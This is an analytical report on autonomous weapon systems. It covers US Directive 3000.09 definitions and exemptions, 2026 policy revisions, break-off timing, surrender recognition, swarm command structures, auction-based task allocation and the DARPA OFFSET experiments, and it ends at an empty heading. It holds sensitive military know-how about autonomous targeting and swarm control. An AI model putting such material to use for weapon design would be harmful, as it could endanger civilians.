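Armed forces call such a chain of actions a detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how American engineers automated it piece by piece. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who argues for keeping weapons with autonomous functions, wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In 1943 a torpedo called Fido began finding German submarines by sound and steering itself towards them. Later systems identified possible targets, pointed them out to operators, ranked them and timed the shot. People handed guidance to machines early and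 with little controversy, and the dispute today is mostly about whether a person or a machine chooses the individual target.

### Three definitions from the Pentagon

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department revised it in January 2023.

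| Term | Meaning in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected |

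An operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous. A stop button lets the crew halt a bad choice, but the weapon is still the one choosing.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but naming a model of tank is not enough. An operator who specifies "the three launchers parked by the bridge" has therefore selected the target, while one who specifies "any launcher of this type between the bridge and the town" has left the selection to the weapon. Work explains that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

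Some weapons are hard to classify under this scheme. One is the CBU-105, which US aircraft dropped during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It released 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and software in each munition selected a vehicle to attack. Because a person had chosen the group, Work counts the weapon as semi-autonomous, although he acknowledges that some readers of the directive disagree. The software's role in the final choice matters if a civilian lorry is caught among the vehicles.

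Other missiles start searching for their target only after launch. The directive calls these semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only what the operator selected. The missile's design doesn't guarantee this, so the label also depends on the crew's procedures. If a crew fired the same missile in a hurry at a crowded road, it might in practice select its own target.

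The directive doesn't cover mines. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that lay in deep water, listened for submarines and could launch a torpedo at one with no person involved. Work notes that it had the attributes of an autonomous weapon but is not officially classed as one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person need not approve each attack, because people can exercise this judgement earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revised directive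 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Robert Work argues that requiring human supervision of every step would do harm. The CBU-105's munitions attack within seconds of release, so approving each attack would take 40 operators. He suggests that under such a rule, commanders might return to unguided weapons, which could do more harm to civilians.

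This is a good argument against requiring 40 separate approvals, but a much weaker one against letting one person cancel the attack before the bomb opens, which would take one operator and a radio link. Work points out, though, when discussing another weapon, that a link adds cost and gives the enemy something to attack.

Work's own principles are more demanding. They require anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians there, to determine whether the attack is lawful. A commander who relies on yesterday's photographs to send a weapon to search a valley for an hour would probably fail that test, while one who has watched the valley all morning could pass it with the same weapon. In Work's view, people remain responsible in either case, because the law binds them and does not allow weapons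 to make legal determinations.

Public statements can make US policy sound stricter than it is. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was responding to questions about a targeting doctrine that the military had revised in April but did not publish. In the doctrine's new chapter on the future, the military envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor, and warns that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09 already allows for both. Some ship defences select and strike incoming missiles in automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if those defences don't count as AI.

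### Review, exemptions and the 2026 rewrite

The directive's main restraint is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and that the weapon will finish an engagement within the intended time and area or, if it cannot, stop or ask its operator for further input. They also require a legal review of the weapon. A modified weapon must go through the process again if its software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

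Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the targets are objects, so a new weapon that selects people by itself needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. Outsiders still can't judge how strict the review is, because the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

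The 2023 wording of these rules may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

The order alarmed some members of Congress. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had also taken coercive measures against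 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, which refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

Analysts disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the Pentagon treat the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The second proposal would close a gap. Suppose one drone finds and ranks vehicles, a program on a server assigns them to a second drone, and that drone attacks them. No person has chosen the targets, yet the supplier of each part could argue that its product doesn't select and engage anything. But a kill chain may include radios, databases and staff officers,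 and reviewing them all could take years.

### Four weapons compared

The definitions are easier to apply to one decision at a time. The table compares typical designs, but individual models differ, especially in whether anyone can call off an attack.

| Decision | Missile homing on a chosen target | Drone that completes its last stretch alone | Loitering weapon sent against radars | Ship's close-in defence in automatic mode |
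|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, area and period | Person | Person | Person | Crew, through the settings |
| Individual target | Person | Person, on a screen | Weapon | Defence system |
| Release | Person | Person | Person launches it, but the weapon starts the attack | Defence system |
| Guidance | Missile | Person, then software | Weapon | Defence system |
| Breaking off | Often nobody | Person, while the link works | Person, if there is a link; otherwise preset limits | Crew, if there is time |
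| Term in the directive | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Senior review | Exempt | Exempt | Required | Exempt if it defends a crewed ship against missiles |

The loitering weapon and the ship's defence both choose their own targets, but the directive exempts only the ship's defence from review. This is reasonable because very few things fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, the engagement lasts seconds, and the crew can switch the system back to manual control when friendly aircraft are near. A loitering weapon may spend a long time over places its operators cannot see. It may recognise a radar by its signal, but the signal does not show who is standing beside the antenna.

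The most important decision a person makes about a loitering weapon is where and for how long it will search. Work describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s. If it reached an enemy ship's estimated position and found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship doing 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is four times as large, about 7,850 square kilometres. With one civilian ship per 200 square kilometres, the missile might encounter about 10 of them in the smaller area and 39 in the larger one, and it could mistake any of them for its target.

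LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in larger or longer searches.

### The last stretch

Many attack drones depend on an operator who watches their video and steers them over a radio link. The link tends to be weakest just before impact, when the drone is low, hills or buildings block the signal, and enemy jammers may be close. Terminal guidance is meant to keep the drone on course even if the link fails. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it in the video and steers the drone towards it.

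The directive treats this as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. That is accurate only while the software follows the same object. If the tracker mistakes one truck for another in smoke, as it did behind the trees, the drone attacks a vehicle that nobody chose. Ending the attack whenever the tracker loses the target would prevent this, but it would also let some real targets escape. A force that cares mainly about hits will therefore be tempted to let the software look again.

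Evidence of how much autonomy such drones have in Ukraine is thin. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. It describes the strikes as remote, so the figure is evidence of drones' importance, not of how many choose or follow targets by themselves. In late 2026 Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine who now works at CSIS, said that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. She doesn't appear to have been speaking for a manufacturer.

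Buyers should treat manufacturers' hit rates with care, though neither the casualty estimate nor Bondar's assessment is such a rate. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the operator to mark a target, and 32 of those hit. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise an 80% success rate for its guidance, while the unit's own rate is 32%. Neither rate shows how many of the 32 hit the vehicle the operator marked.

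### Breaking off

An order to cancel a strike must arrive while the weapon can still turn away. If a person needs three seconds to notice a bus and four to decide, and the command and the turn take another three, the total is ten seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, and a missile at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres. If the bus appears when the weapon is closer than that, the order will come too late to prevent the hit. There must also be somewhere safe for the weapon to come down, because an explosive that turns away from a road may land on the houses beside it.

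The point after which an attack cannot be stopped differs for each weapon in the table. A ship's gun can cease fire at once, but nobody can recall the rounds already in the air. Some missiles cannot receive commands after launch. A loitering weapon can often return to circling if it has not begun its final dive.

The main advantage of last-stretch guidance is that the drone can continue its attack after the link fails, but the operator can then no longer cancel it. A designer could make the drone abandon the attack whenever it loses contact, but jamming would then stop the attack, which the guidance is meant to prevent. The practical compromise is to limit how long the drone may continue without a link. A limit of three seconds leaves much less time than one of three minutes for a bus to arrive after the operator loses the ability to cancel.

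### When the facts change after selection

Suppose the weapon needs 60 seconds to reach the rocket launcher, which drives off at 15 metres per second. The launcher will be 900 metres away at impact. A weapon aimed at fixed coordinates will hit an empty road or whatever has stopped there since, while one that follows the launcher may follow it into a village. The directive still classes both weapons as semi-autonomous because its definition depends on who selected the target, not on whether the selection still makes sense. It covers the consequences separately as "unintended engagement", which includes force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack and unacceptable collateral damage. An officer's approval should therefore expire, just as an identification should.

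Surrender is harder because the target remains the same person. The law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whom wounds have left defenceless, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A classifier that recognises soldiers by uniform and weapon may produce the same result before and after a soldier raises their hands. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but soldiers also raise their arms to climb a wall, and a wounded man may be unable to signal at all. Ukrainian drone crews have accepted surrenders from soldiers who gestured at the camera, but this depended on a person watching the video and deciding not to attack.

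The problem of surrender arises for weapons aimed at vehicles, because the crew may climb out and give up, but not for a ship's defence against missiles. The operators of a radar may switch it off because they are surrendering or because they hope to hide. Whatever their reason, a loitering weapon will spare them if it breaks off when the signal stops, but will still attack if it has stored the radar's position.

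A civilian who enters the area may make an attack on a launcher unlawful, even though the launcher is still a lawful target. Someone has to judge again whether the expected harm is excessive. If nobody can do this after activation, the commander has to allow beforehand for people who have not yet arrived. If civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one arrives within ten minutes is 1 − *e*^(−10/120), or about 8%. Over two hours it is 63%. An area that was empty when the commander approved the search can therefore become unsuitable for an autonomous weapon without any malfunction.

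### Permissions in the pirate mission

A mission plan can attach a separate permission to each decision instead of treating "engage" as one step. In one of the Naval Postgraduate School's example missions, robots help defend a merchant ship from pirates in small boats who are trying to seize it. Each goal ends in success, failure or exception, as in the school's rescue mission. The school requires that responsible humans remain in charge of lethal force.

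The plan below is an illustration of how permissions could work in such a mission, not the school's own list of steps.

| Goal | Permission or condition | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find boats near the ship | Stay inside the patrol area | Return to the area and report |
| Identify the boats | Two independent signs of an attack | Keep watching and treat them as unknown |
| Warn them off | Standing permission from the captain | Ask the crew to give the warning |
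| Use lethal force | An officer's approval for these boats, valid for two minutes | Hold fire |
| Continue the attack | The boats are still attacking and nobody has surrendered | Break off |

The approval to use lethal force specifies who gives it, which boats it covers and when it ends. If another boat appears, or the two minutes run out, the robot needs a new approval. In the fifth row, whether to break off is reconsidered throughout the attack, because permission to start does not extend to finishing. The warning comes first because piracy is normally a law enforcement matter, where limits on lethal force are stricter than under the law of war.

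Software can thoroughly check part of this plan. In December 2020 Jon Cefalu demonstrated a program for the school that tests every variation of a mission and detects loops in its logic. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, which produced interesting and "occasionally outlandish" responses. Exhaustive testing could establish that no path through the plan reaches lethal force without an officer's approval. It would not establish that a mission contains all the ethical constraints it needs, and the school lists that check as future work.

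Neither check would establish that the boats belong to pirates. In 2012 Italian marines guarding a tanker off India shot dead two fishermen whom they had taken for pirates. A robot following the plan above might have sent an officer the same misleading picture, and the officer might have approved the attack. The second sign of an attack, a boat that comes close and fails to answer the radio, might not have helped either, because a fishing crew tending its nets could do both.

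### Could machines follow the rules better?

Supporters of autonomous weapons hope to prevent errors like the one that killed the fishermen. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. People made most of those mistakes. He also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while its commanders were dealing with gunboats and other aircraft. All 290 people on the airliner died. Software does not get tired or angry, and an uncrewed vehicle has no one on board to protect, so it can wait for a better look when a frightened soldier might fire.

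Better accuracy has already saved civilians. According to Work, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped over Germany in the Second World War exploded more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Modern guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less. This gain comes from better guidance, so it is much weaker evidence that a machine can choose targets well.

Work's claim that such weapons have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades has the same weakness. Most of the combat record he describes comes from weapons that attacked targets a person had chosen. Among his examples of autonomous weapons, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile never saw combat, LOCAAS never entered service, and CAPTOR was built for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. That leaves mainly air defences, whose record is mixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British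 Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Critics reply that the law requires an understanding of context that recognition software lacks. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier about to surrender, and all three may look almost the same in an image. Supporters can fairly answer that soldiers get these judgements wrong too. But a soldier can notice that something is odd and ask about it. Work himself warns that current AI is brittle when circumstances are unexpected or the context changes.

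Brittle software can misidentify more targets overall than soldiers do, even if it misidentifies fewer in familiar conditions. Suppose soldiers misidentify 2% of targets, and software misidentifies 1% in familiar conditions but 30% in unfamiliar ones. If one encounter in 20 is unfamiliar, the software's overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45%, which is higher than the soldiers' rate if theirs stays at 2%. The software's errors will also cluster. When an enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of tarpaulin, every drone with the same software may make the same mistake at the same time.

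Finding such a change requires someone to keep checking the weapon after it enters service. A force that doesn't measure its weapons' errors also cannot know that they make fewer than soldiers do. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 10 projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

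Comparing a machine with an unaided soldier also leaves out a person who has the machine's help. If software recognises launchers better than people do, it can warn an officer that the vehicle on the screen is probably not one. Some work suggests that better data processing might have prevented the Vincennes disaster. That may be right, but the Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so the crew needed help understanding data they already had. An automatic defence is easy to justify against a missile that will arrive in ten seconds, because there may be no time for such help. If the target is a truck that the aircraft has been following for an hour, the software has time to give its answer and the officer has time to look.

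## Swarming and dividing work

Three aircraft can watch more of a coast road than one if they don't all follow the same truck. Someone has to divide the road among them, and redivide it when one flies home. A crew can do this by radio for three aircraft, but with a hundred, software has to do most of it, and the crew approves the arrangement without seeing every detail.

### What counts as a swarm

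Technical definitions of a swarm depend on how the vehicles coordinate, although people often use the word for any large number of drones. Giles's 2018 dissertation, *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, defines a swarm as 20 or more similar, self-organised aircraft that perform a mission through local interactions under decentralised control. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, by Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, sets the minimum at three vehicles and proposes central control. *Swarming and Counterswarming*, from the Australian Army's research centre, quotes one definition that requires a team to align its actions in space and time, and another that requires collective behaviour to arise from simple rules. A supplier can therefore correctly advertise three centrally controlled vehicles as a swarm.

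According to an article in War on the Rocks, "a deluge is not a swarm", because numbers alone don't make vehicles coordinate and adapt. A practical test is to remove one vehicle and see whether the others adapt.

| Arrangement | Who coordinates it | What happens when one vehicle drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Mass launch | Planners, before take-off | The others keep to their own routes |
| Centrally steered formation | One computer | A gap stays until the computer moves the others |
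| Swarm | The vehicles, by sensing or messaging each other | The others share out its work |
| Mixed team | People, software or both | The team may lose a skill that no other vehicle has |
| Crewed aircraft with uncrewed partners | The crew | The crew gives its task to another partner |

Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* describes a formation in which one system directs each drone step by step. The paper's objection is that a commander cannot give such a group a mission-type order, which sets a purpose and leaves the method to those who carry it out.

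The supplier Roke's *Squads vs Swarms* (2025) compares a swarm with a mixed team, which it calls a squad, for surveying a nuclear site after a natural disaster. Identical vehicles could spread out, measure radiation and carry on if one got stuck. A squad could do more, because its aircraft could survey from a safe distance while wheeled, tracked and four-legged robots worked on the ground. But if only one robot in the squad can climb stairs, losing it ends the survey upstairs. Clough, who developed one of the autonomy scales, includes the same trade-off in his definitions by describing members of a swarm as expendable and members of a team as critical.

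Pairing crewed aircraft with uncrewed partners, such as the Ghost Bat, is a separate arrangement because the drones do not need to communicate with each other. The pilot can give each one its task. The pilot is closer to the drones than a ground station would be, but also has an aircraft to fly and may be under attack.

### Who gives the orders

Giles describes four command structures, which she takes from a scheme by the researcher Dekker. They differ most when something breaks.

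| Structure | How it works | If a vehicle is lost | If a link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary leader | One vehicle combines everyone's sensor data and sends out a shared picture | Losing the leader interrupts the picture until another takes over | Vehicles beyond the leader's reach lose the picture and may choose a second leader |
| Fixed hierarchy | Reports go up a chain of command and orders come down | Losing a vehicle in the middle cuts off those below it | The vehicles below the break stop receiving orders |
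| No leader | The vehicles reach decisions together | The group loses that vehicle's work and little else | Each part of the group decides separately, so both may take the same job |
| Insect-like | Each vehicle follows simple rules about what is near it | The group loses that vehicle's work and little else | Vehicles stop reacting to neighbours they cannot sense, and nobody has an overall picture |

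Giles rates the leaderless structure as robust and easy to enlarge. She rates a structure with a temporary leader as only somewhat robust, because one vehicle does most of the processing, and as unsuitable for large or widely scattered groups. Designers can also mix structures. For example, a US Navy air-defence network shares its sensor picture without a leader but uses a temporary leader to select targets.

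She also mentions controlling every vehicle from one central station, but rejects this for swarms because the station is a single point of failure and needs too much radio capacity. The largest field test of the period nevertheless used a central program to assign tasks. Its radios formed a mesh, in which any vehicle can pass on another's messages, so only the communications were decentralised. A buyer told that a swarm is "decentralised" should ask whether the supplier means its communications or its decisions.

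### Dividing work by auction

In an auction, software announces a job, each vehicle replies with an estimate of what the job would cost it, and a rule picks the winner. Suppose two vehicles have to search two areas, one each, and they bid the minutes they would need:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 4 | 5 |
| Vehicle B | 5 | 12 |

The simplest rule is to accept the lowest bid first. The lowest is A's bid of 4 minutes for area 1, so A gets that area. B is left with area 2, where it needs 12 minutes, and the total is 16. If A took area 2 and B took area 1, each would need 5 minutes and the total would be 10. Working at the same time, they would also finish after 5 minutes instead of 12.

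Both vehicles bid accurately and searched as fast as they could. The lost time came from the rule for combining their bids. A better rule compares how many minutes each vehicle would lose by not getting area 1. A would lose one minute (5 − 4) and B would lose seven (12 − 5), so B should get area 1.

The same poor result can have a different cause. Suppose the software uses the better rule, but jamming blocks B's bid for area 1. The software then has only B's bid for area 2, so it gives B that area, and the search again takes 16 minutes in total. A log that records only "A searched area 1, B searched area 2" would be identical in both cases, and an investigator reading it might even conclude that B was slow. To find the cause, the investigator needs every bid, including the losing ones, the time each arrived, and the rule that chose between them.

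A person also has to decide what the auction should minimise. If A needed 1 minute for area 1 and 6 for area 2, and B needed 6 and 10, giving area 1 to A and area 2 to B would take less total flying time than the reverse, 11 minutes against 12. But the search would last 10 minutes instead of 6. Saving total flying time makes sense for a routine patrol, while a crew looking for a sailor in cold water would want the shorter search.

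Northrop Grumman's team used auctions to control the swarm described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. Each vehicle calculated its bid from its distance to the task, battery, condition and a few other factors, and a central program compared the bids and assigned the tasks. The team preferred a central auction because it reduced radio traffic and made clear which vehicles would take which tasks. Each bid message identified the sender, the task and the tactic it belonged to, so a log of those messages and the final assignments would contain most of what an investigator needs.

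Vehicles could not receive new tasks if the central program failed or could not reach them. Another company, Heron Systems, tested a replacement at Fort Benning in which the vehicles ran the auction among themselves. A vehicle out of contact with the operator could still receive tasks through its neighbours. That kept the mission going, but a vehicle could also start a new task while the operator was unable to stop it.

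### Drawing orders for 174 vehicles

The Northrop Grumman system came out of OFFSET, a DARPA programme for swarms in cities that ran from 2017 to 2021. Few later tests have such a detailed public account. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the aim was to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots.

The operator drew a circle on a map to call up Overhead Scan, a tactic that divides an area into cells and sends aircraft to look at them. The operator then sketched the area and could set the height, cell size and number of aircraft. Joining two tactics with a line made the second wait for the first and, by default, run only if the first succeeded. This is a safer default for failures than the Naval Postgraduate School's. The operator could also add logical conditions, such as starting a back-up search if the first one failed,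 and could cancel a tactic by scribbling over it.

The final experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. One opening plan had three steps:

1. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town from above.
2. After a minute, small quadcopters began three closer scans.
3. A minute later, ground robots drove north along routes that the operator had drawn.

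The operator needed only nine tactics and 14 sketched areas, routes and points to start all this. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 objects in the first 20 minutes. The objects were printed markers that stood for people, bombs and other items, so the result is evidence of how well the swarm covered the town, but little evidence of whether its cameras could recognise a real bomb.

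At its largest, the swarm had 174 vehicles working at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That is above the paper's goal of 150 vehicles for one operator but below the goals given elsewhere. Before the test, Janes reported that Northrop Grumman and its competitor Raytheon BBN would each try for more than 200, and the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* gives the programme's aim as more than 250.

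The "one operator" who gave the swarm its commands worked with a commander who decided on the plan, an engineer who watched the vehicles' condition, and an officer who ran field operations. Eight or nine people helped on the ground, and a network engineer came from the radio manufacturer. The total was 13 or 14 people, or about 13 vehicles per person. The core team were experts in the system, and the study with ordinary users had yet to take place.

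Much of the mission did not work. It had four phases, from reconnaissance to an assault and the capture of key ground, and Northrop Grumman's team took part mainly in the first. The ground robots could not determine their positions or sense their surroundings well enough to enter buildings. The operator tried to send them against hostile markers, but the same positioning and sensing problems often stopped them. At times the operator had no suitable tactic left to order, and vehicles stood idle. When one vehicle failed at a task, others had to take over the task, so unreliable vehicles disrupted the whole group's plan.

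The experiment therefore showed that one person, with considerable help, could start and direct a large search, but not that the same person could direct an attack through a town.

### Coordinated, or only numerous?

In 2026 thousands of Ukrainian drones attacked targets around Russia's Baltic ports. Their numbers are not evidence that they coordinated, because drones can arrive together without exchanging messages in flight if planners give them the same arrival time. The US Navy's swarm planning software runs before launch, which is also different from drones dividing work in the air.

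By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer in combat, mostly with about three drones at a time. People picked the target, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. If the units' accounts are accurate, this was real coordination, although Giles would not call three drones a swarm. Proving such coordination in a mass attack would require message logs, or several cases in which surviving drones took over the work of those shot down.

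### What a person can approve

An officer can control a group in three main ways, which leave very different amounts to the software.

| What the person approves | What the person fixes | What the software settles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle's act | Which vehicle does what, every time | How to carry it out | One person cannot keep up with a large group |
| A tactic | The area, height, number of vehicles and what comes next | Which vehicle does which part | The person may not foresee the combined effect |
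| An outcome with limits | The result wanted and what must not happen | The movements and the division of work | Anything the limits leave out is allowed |

Having a person approve each act gives the closest control but works only for small groups. According to research that Giles cites, one person can directly control at most five or six aircraft.

With OFFSET's sketches, the operator approved tactics, which kept the commands short but left the software to infer part of their meaning. For example, a scan applied to the building nearest the symbol on the map, so a symbol a few metres out of place could send the aircraft to the wrong building. The operator would notice a misdirected scan and try again. For an attack, the software should first highlight the building and have the operator confirm it.

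Two other OFFSET projects let the user approve an outcome. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws how the vehicles should be distributed and watches them approach that pattern. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method in which each vehicle keeps comparing where the group has spent its time with where the user wants it spent, and moves to reduce the difference. If the user wants 70% of the searching done in the north and the group has divided its time equally, the vehicles then spend more time in the north. When communications fail, each vehicle can still search on its own. The method was meant to spare the user from supervising every vehicle, but the team had not yet measured whether it reduced mental effort.

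Approving an outcome with a limit and letting the vehicles divide the work among themselves works well for searching, because a wrong distribution wastes time and can be corrected. "Destroy the launchers in this valley" is also an outcome with a limit, but approving it leaves the choice of each target to the group. An officer can keep that choice by approving an attack on one launcher and letting the vehicles settle by auction which of them will make it. The approval then has to cover the differences between vehicles, because a larger warhead or an approach over a village could change the expected harm to civilians.

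A person may also approve a whole plan in advance. In *Hierarchical Plan Execution for Cooperative UxV Missions*, software works out possible plans from military doctrine and describes them briefly to a commander, who chooses one. Each task in the plan has conditions for starting, interrupting, repeating and finishing, so the software does not need to write a new plan whenever the situation changes, and the commander can in principle see every reaction beforehand.

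The simulated demonstration shows how much that commander has to notice. Four armed ground vehicles defend three bridges, one at each bridge and one in reserve, while an aircraft watches for attackers. When an enemy approaches the northern bridge, the reserve joins the vehicle there. When another approaches the southern bridge, the vehicle from the middle bridge leaves to help. The defenders win both fights but leave the middle bridge unguarded during them. That may be a sensible risk, but the commander could find it in the plan only by working through two attacks at once.

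The plan also starts an engagement as soon as a defender sees an enemy vehicle. Every approaching vehicle in the simulation is an enemy, but on a real bridge one could be carrying a family fleeing the fighting. The commander would have approved the plan hours earlier, without knowing who would be in that vehicle. An interrupt condition such as "stop if identification is uncertain" would help only if a person or machine could recognise the uncertainty.

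The human role can also differ from step to step. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides cooperation into five steps: splitting up the mission, checking what each vehicle can do, allocating tasks, ordering them, and reallocating them later. In the paper's example, a person does the first two steps, the vehicles allocate and order the tasks by auction with no human involvement, and a person monitors any reallocation. Because a human can be in, on or out of the loop at each step, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations. That is too many to use as grades for comparing systems, but the five steps make a good checklist for a commander who wants to know which decisions need human approval.

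### Does emergent behaviour escape control?

Emergent behaviour is something a group does that none of its members does alone, such as a line of drones relaying a signal over a hill. Some worry that because nobody writes such behaviour down as an instruction, nobody can approve it or rule it out. Defenders of swarms reply that a commander does not need to predict every pattern, as long as the group stays within limits that engineers can test.

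The reply is convincing for limits that each vehicle can check by itself. Suppose ten aircraft must each stay within 500 metres of a neighbour. They could form a line 4.5 kilometres long (nine gaps of 500 metres), and the far end could reach a village that nobody meant to search, even though every aircraft obeyed the rule. A boundary around the village prevents this whatever shape the group takes, because each aircraft compares its own position with the map. The boundary can still fail if an aircraft miscalculates its position, but that can also happen to an aircraft operating alone.

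Limits on the group's total are harder to enforce. Suppose a commander allows two weapon releases, and after the first, jamming splits the group in half. Each half has a record of one release remaining, and if both use it, the total is three. The commander can avoid this by giving one permission to each of two aircraft before launch and none to the rest. If the group loses touch with one of them, it may make fewer releases than the commander allowed, but not more. This method doesn't work for a requirement to act, such as "keep one aircraft over the road", because an aircraft that has lost contact cannot tell whether another is still there.

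Testing is also less reassuring for groups than for single vehicles. Giles used a program called Monterey Phoenix to generate possible sequences of events in her missions. It revealed potentially undesirable behaviour in a battle between two swarms, and she revised the model. This is good evidence that such checks find mistakes before flight. But her study left out the interactions between individual aircraft, which produce most emergent behaviour.

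*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a related gap between Northrop Grumman's two simulators. The detailed simulator ran the vehicles' real software but could handle only about ten vehicles on one computer. The simple one could handle more than 100, but it imitated the software's responses instead of running it. It could therefore run a tactic with the whole swarm on one laptop, but without the position and sensor errors that later stopped the ground robots at Fort Campbell.

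Some faults appear only when a group grows. The team's first messaging system worked for a few tens of vehicles on the mesh network, but with more it lost so much data that the network became practically unusable. If each vehicle sends a separate message to every other, 10 vehicles send 90 messages and 200 vehicles send 39,800. The team solved the problem by writing its own system, in which a vehicle transmits each message once for all the others.

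An emergency stop is the crudest limit on a group, and it also has side effects. In the OFFSET system, the operator could use a separate radio channel to make every aircraft land at once and switch off its motors. This was a sensible precaution on a training range, but over an inhabited town, 84 aircraft would come down on streets and roofs, wherever they were at the time.

Losses also shrink a group during a mission. A commander who approves 60 aircraft may have 25 an hour later, spread across an area that testers assumed 60 would cover. The approval should therefore set both a minimum and a maximum number of aircraft, based on the group sizes that testers have tried, and specify what the remaining aircraft do if the group falls below the minimum.

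## Requesting human guidance

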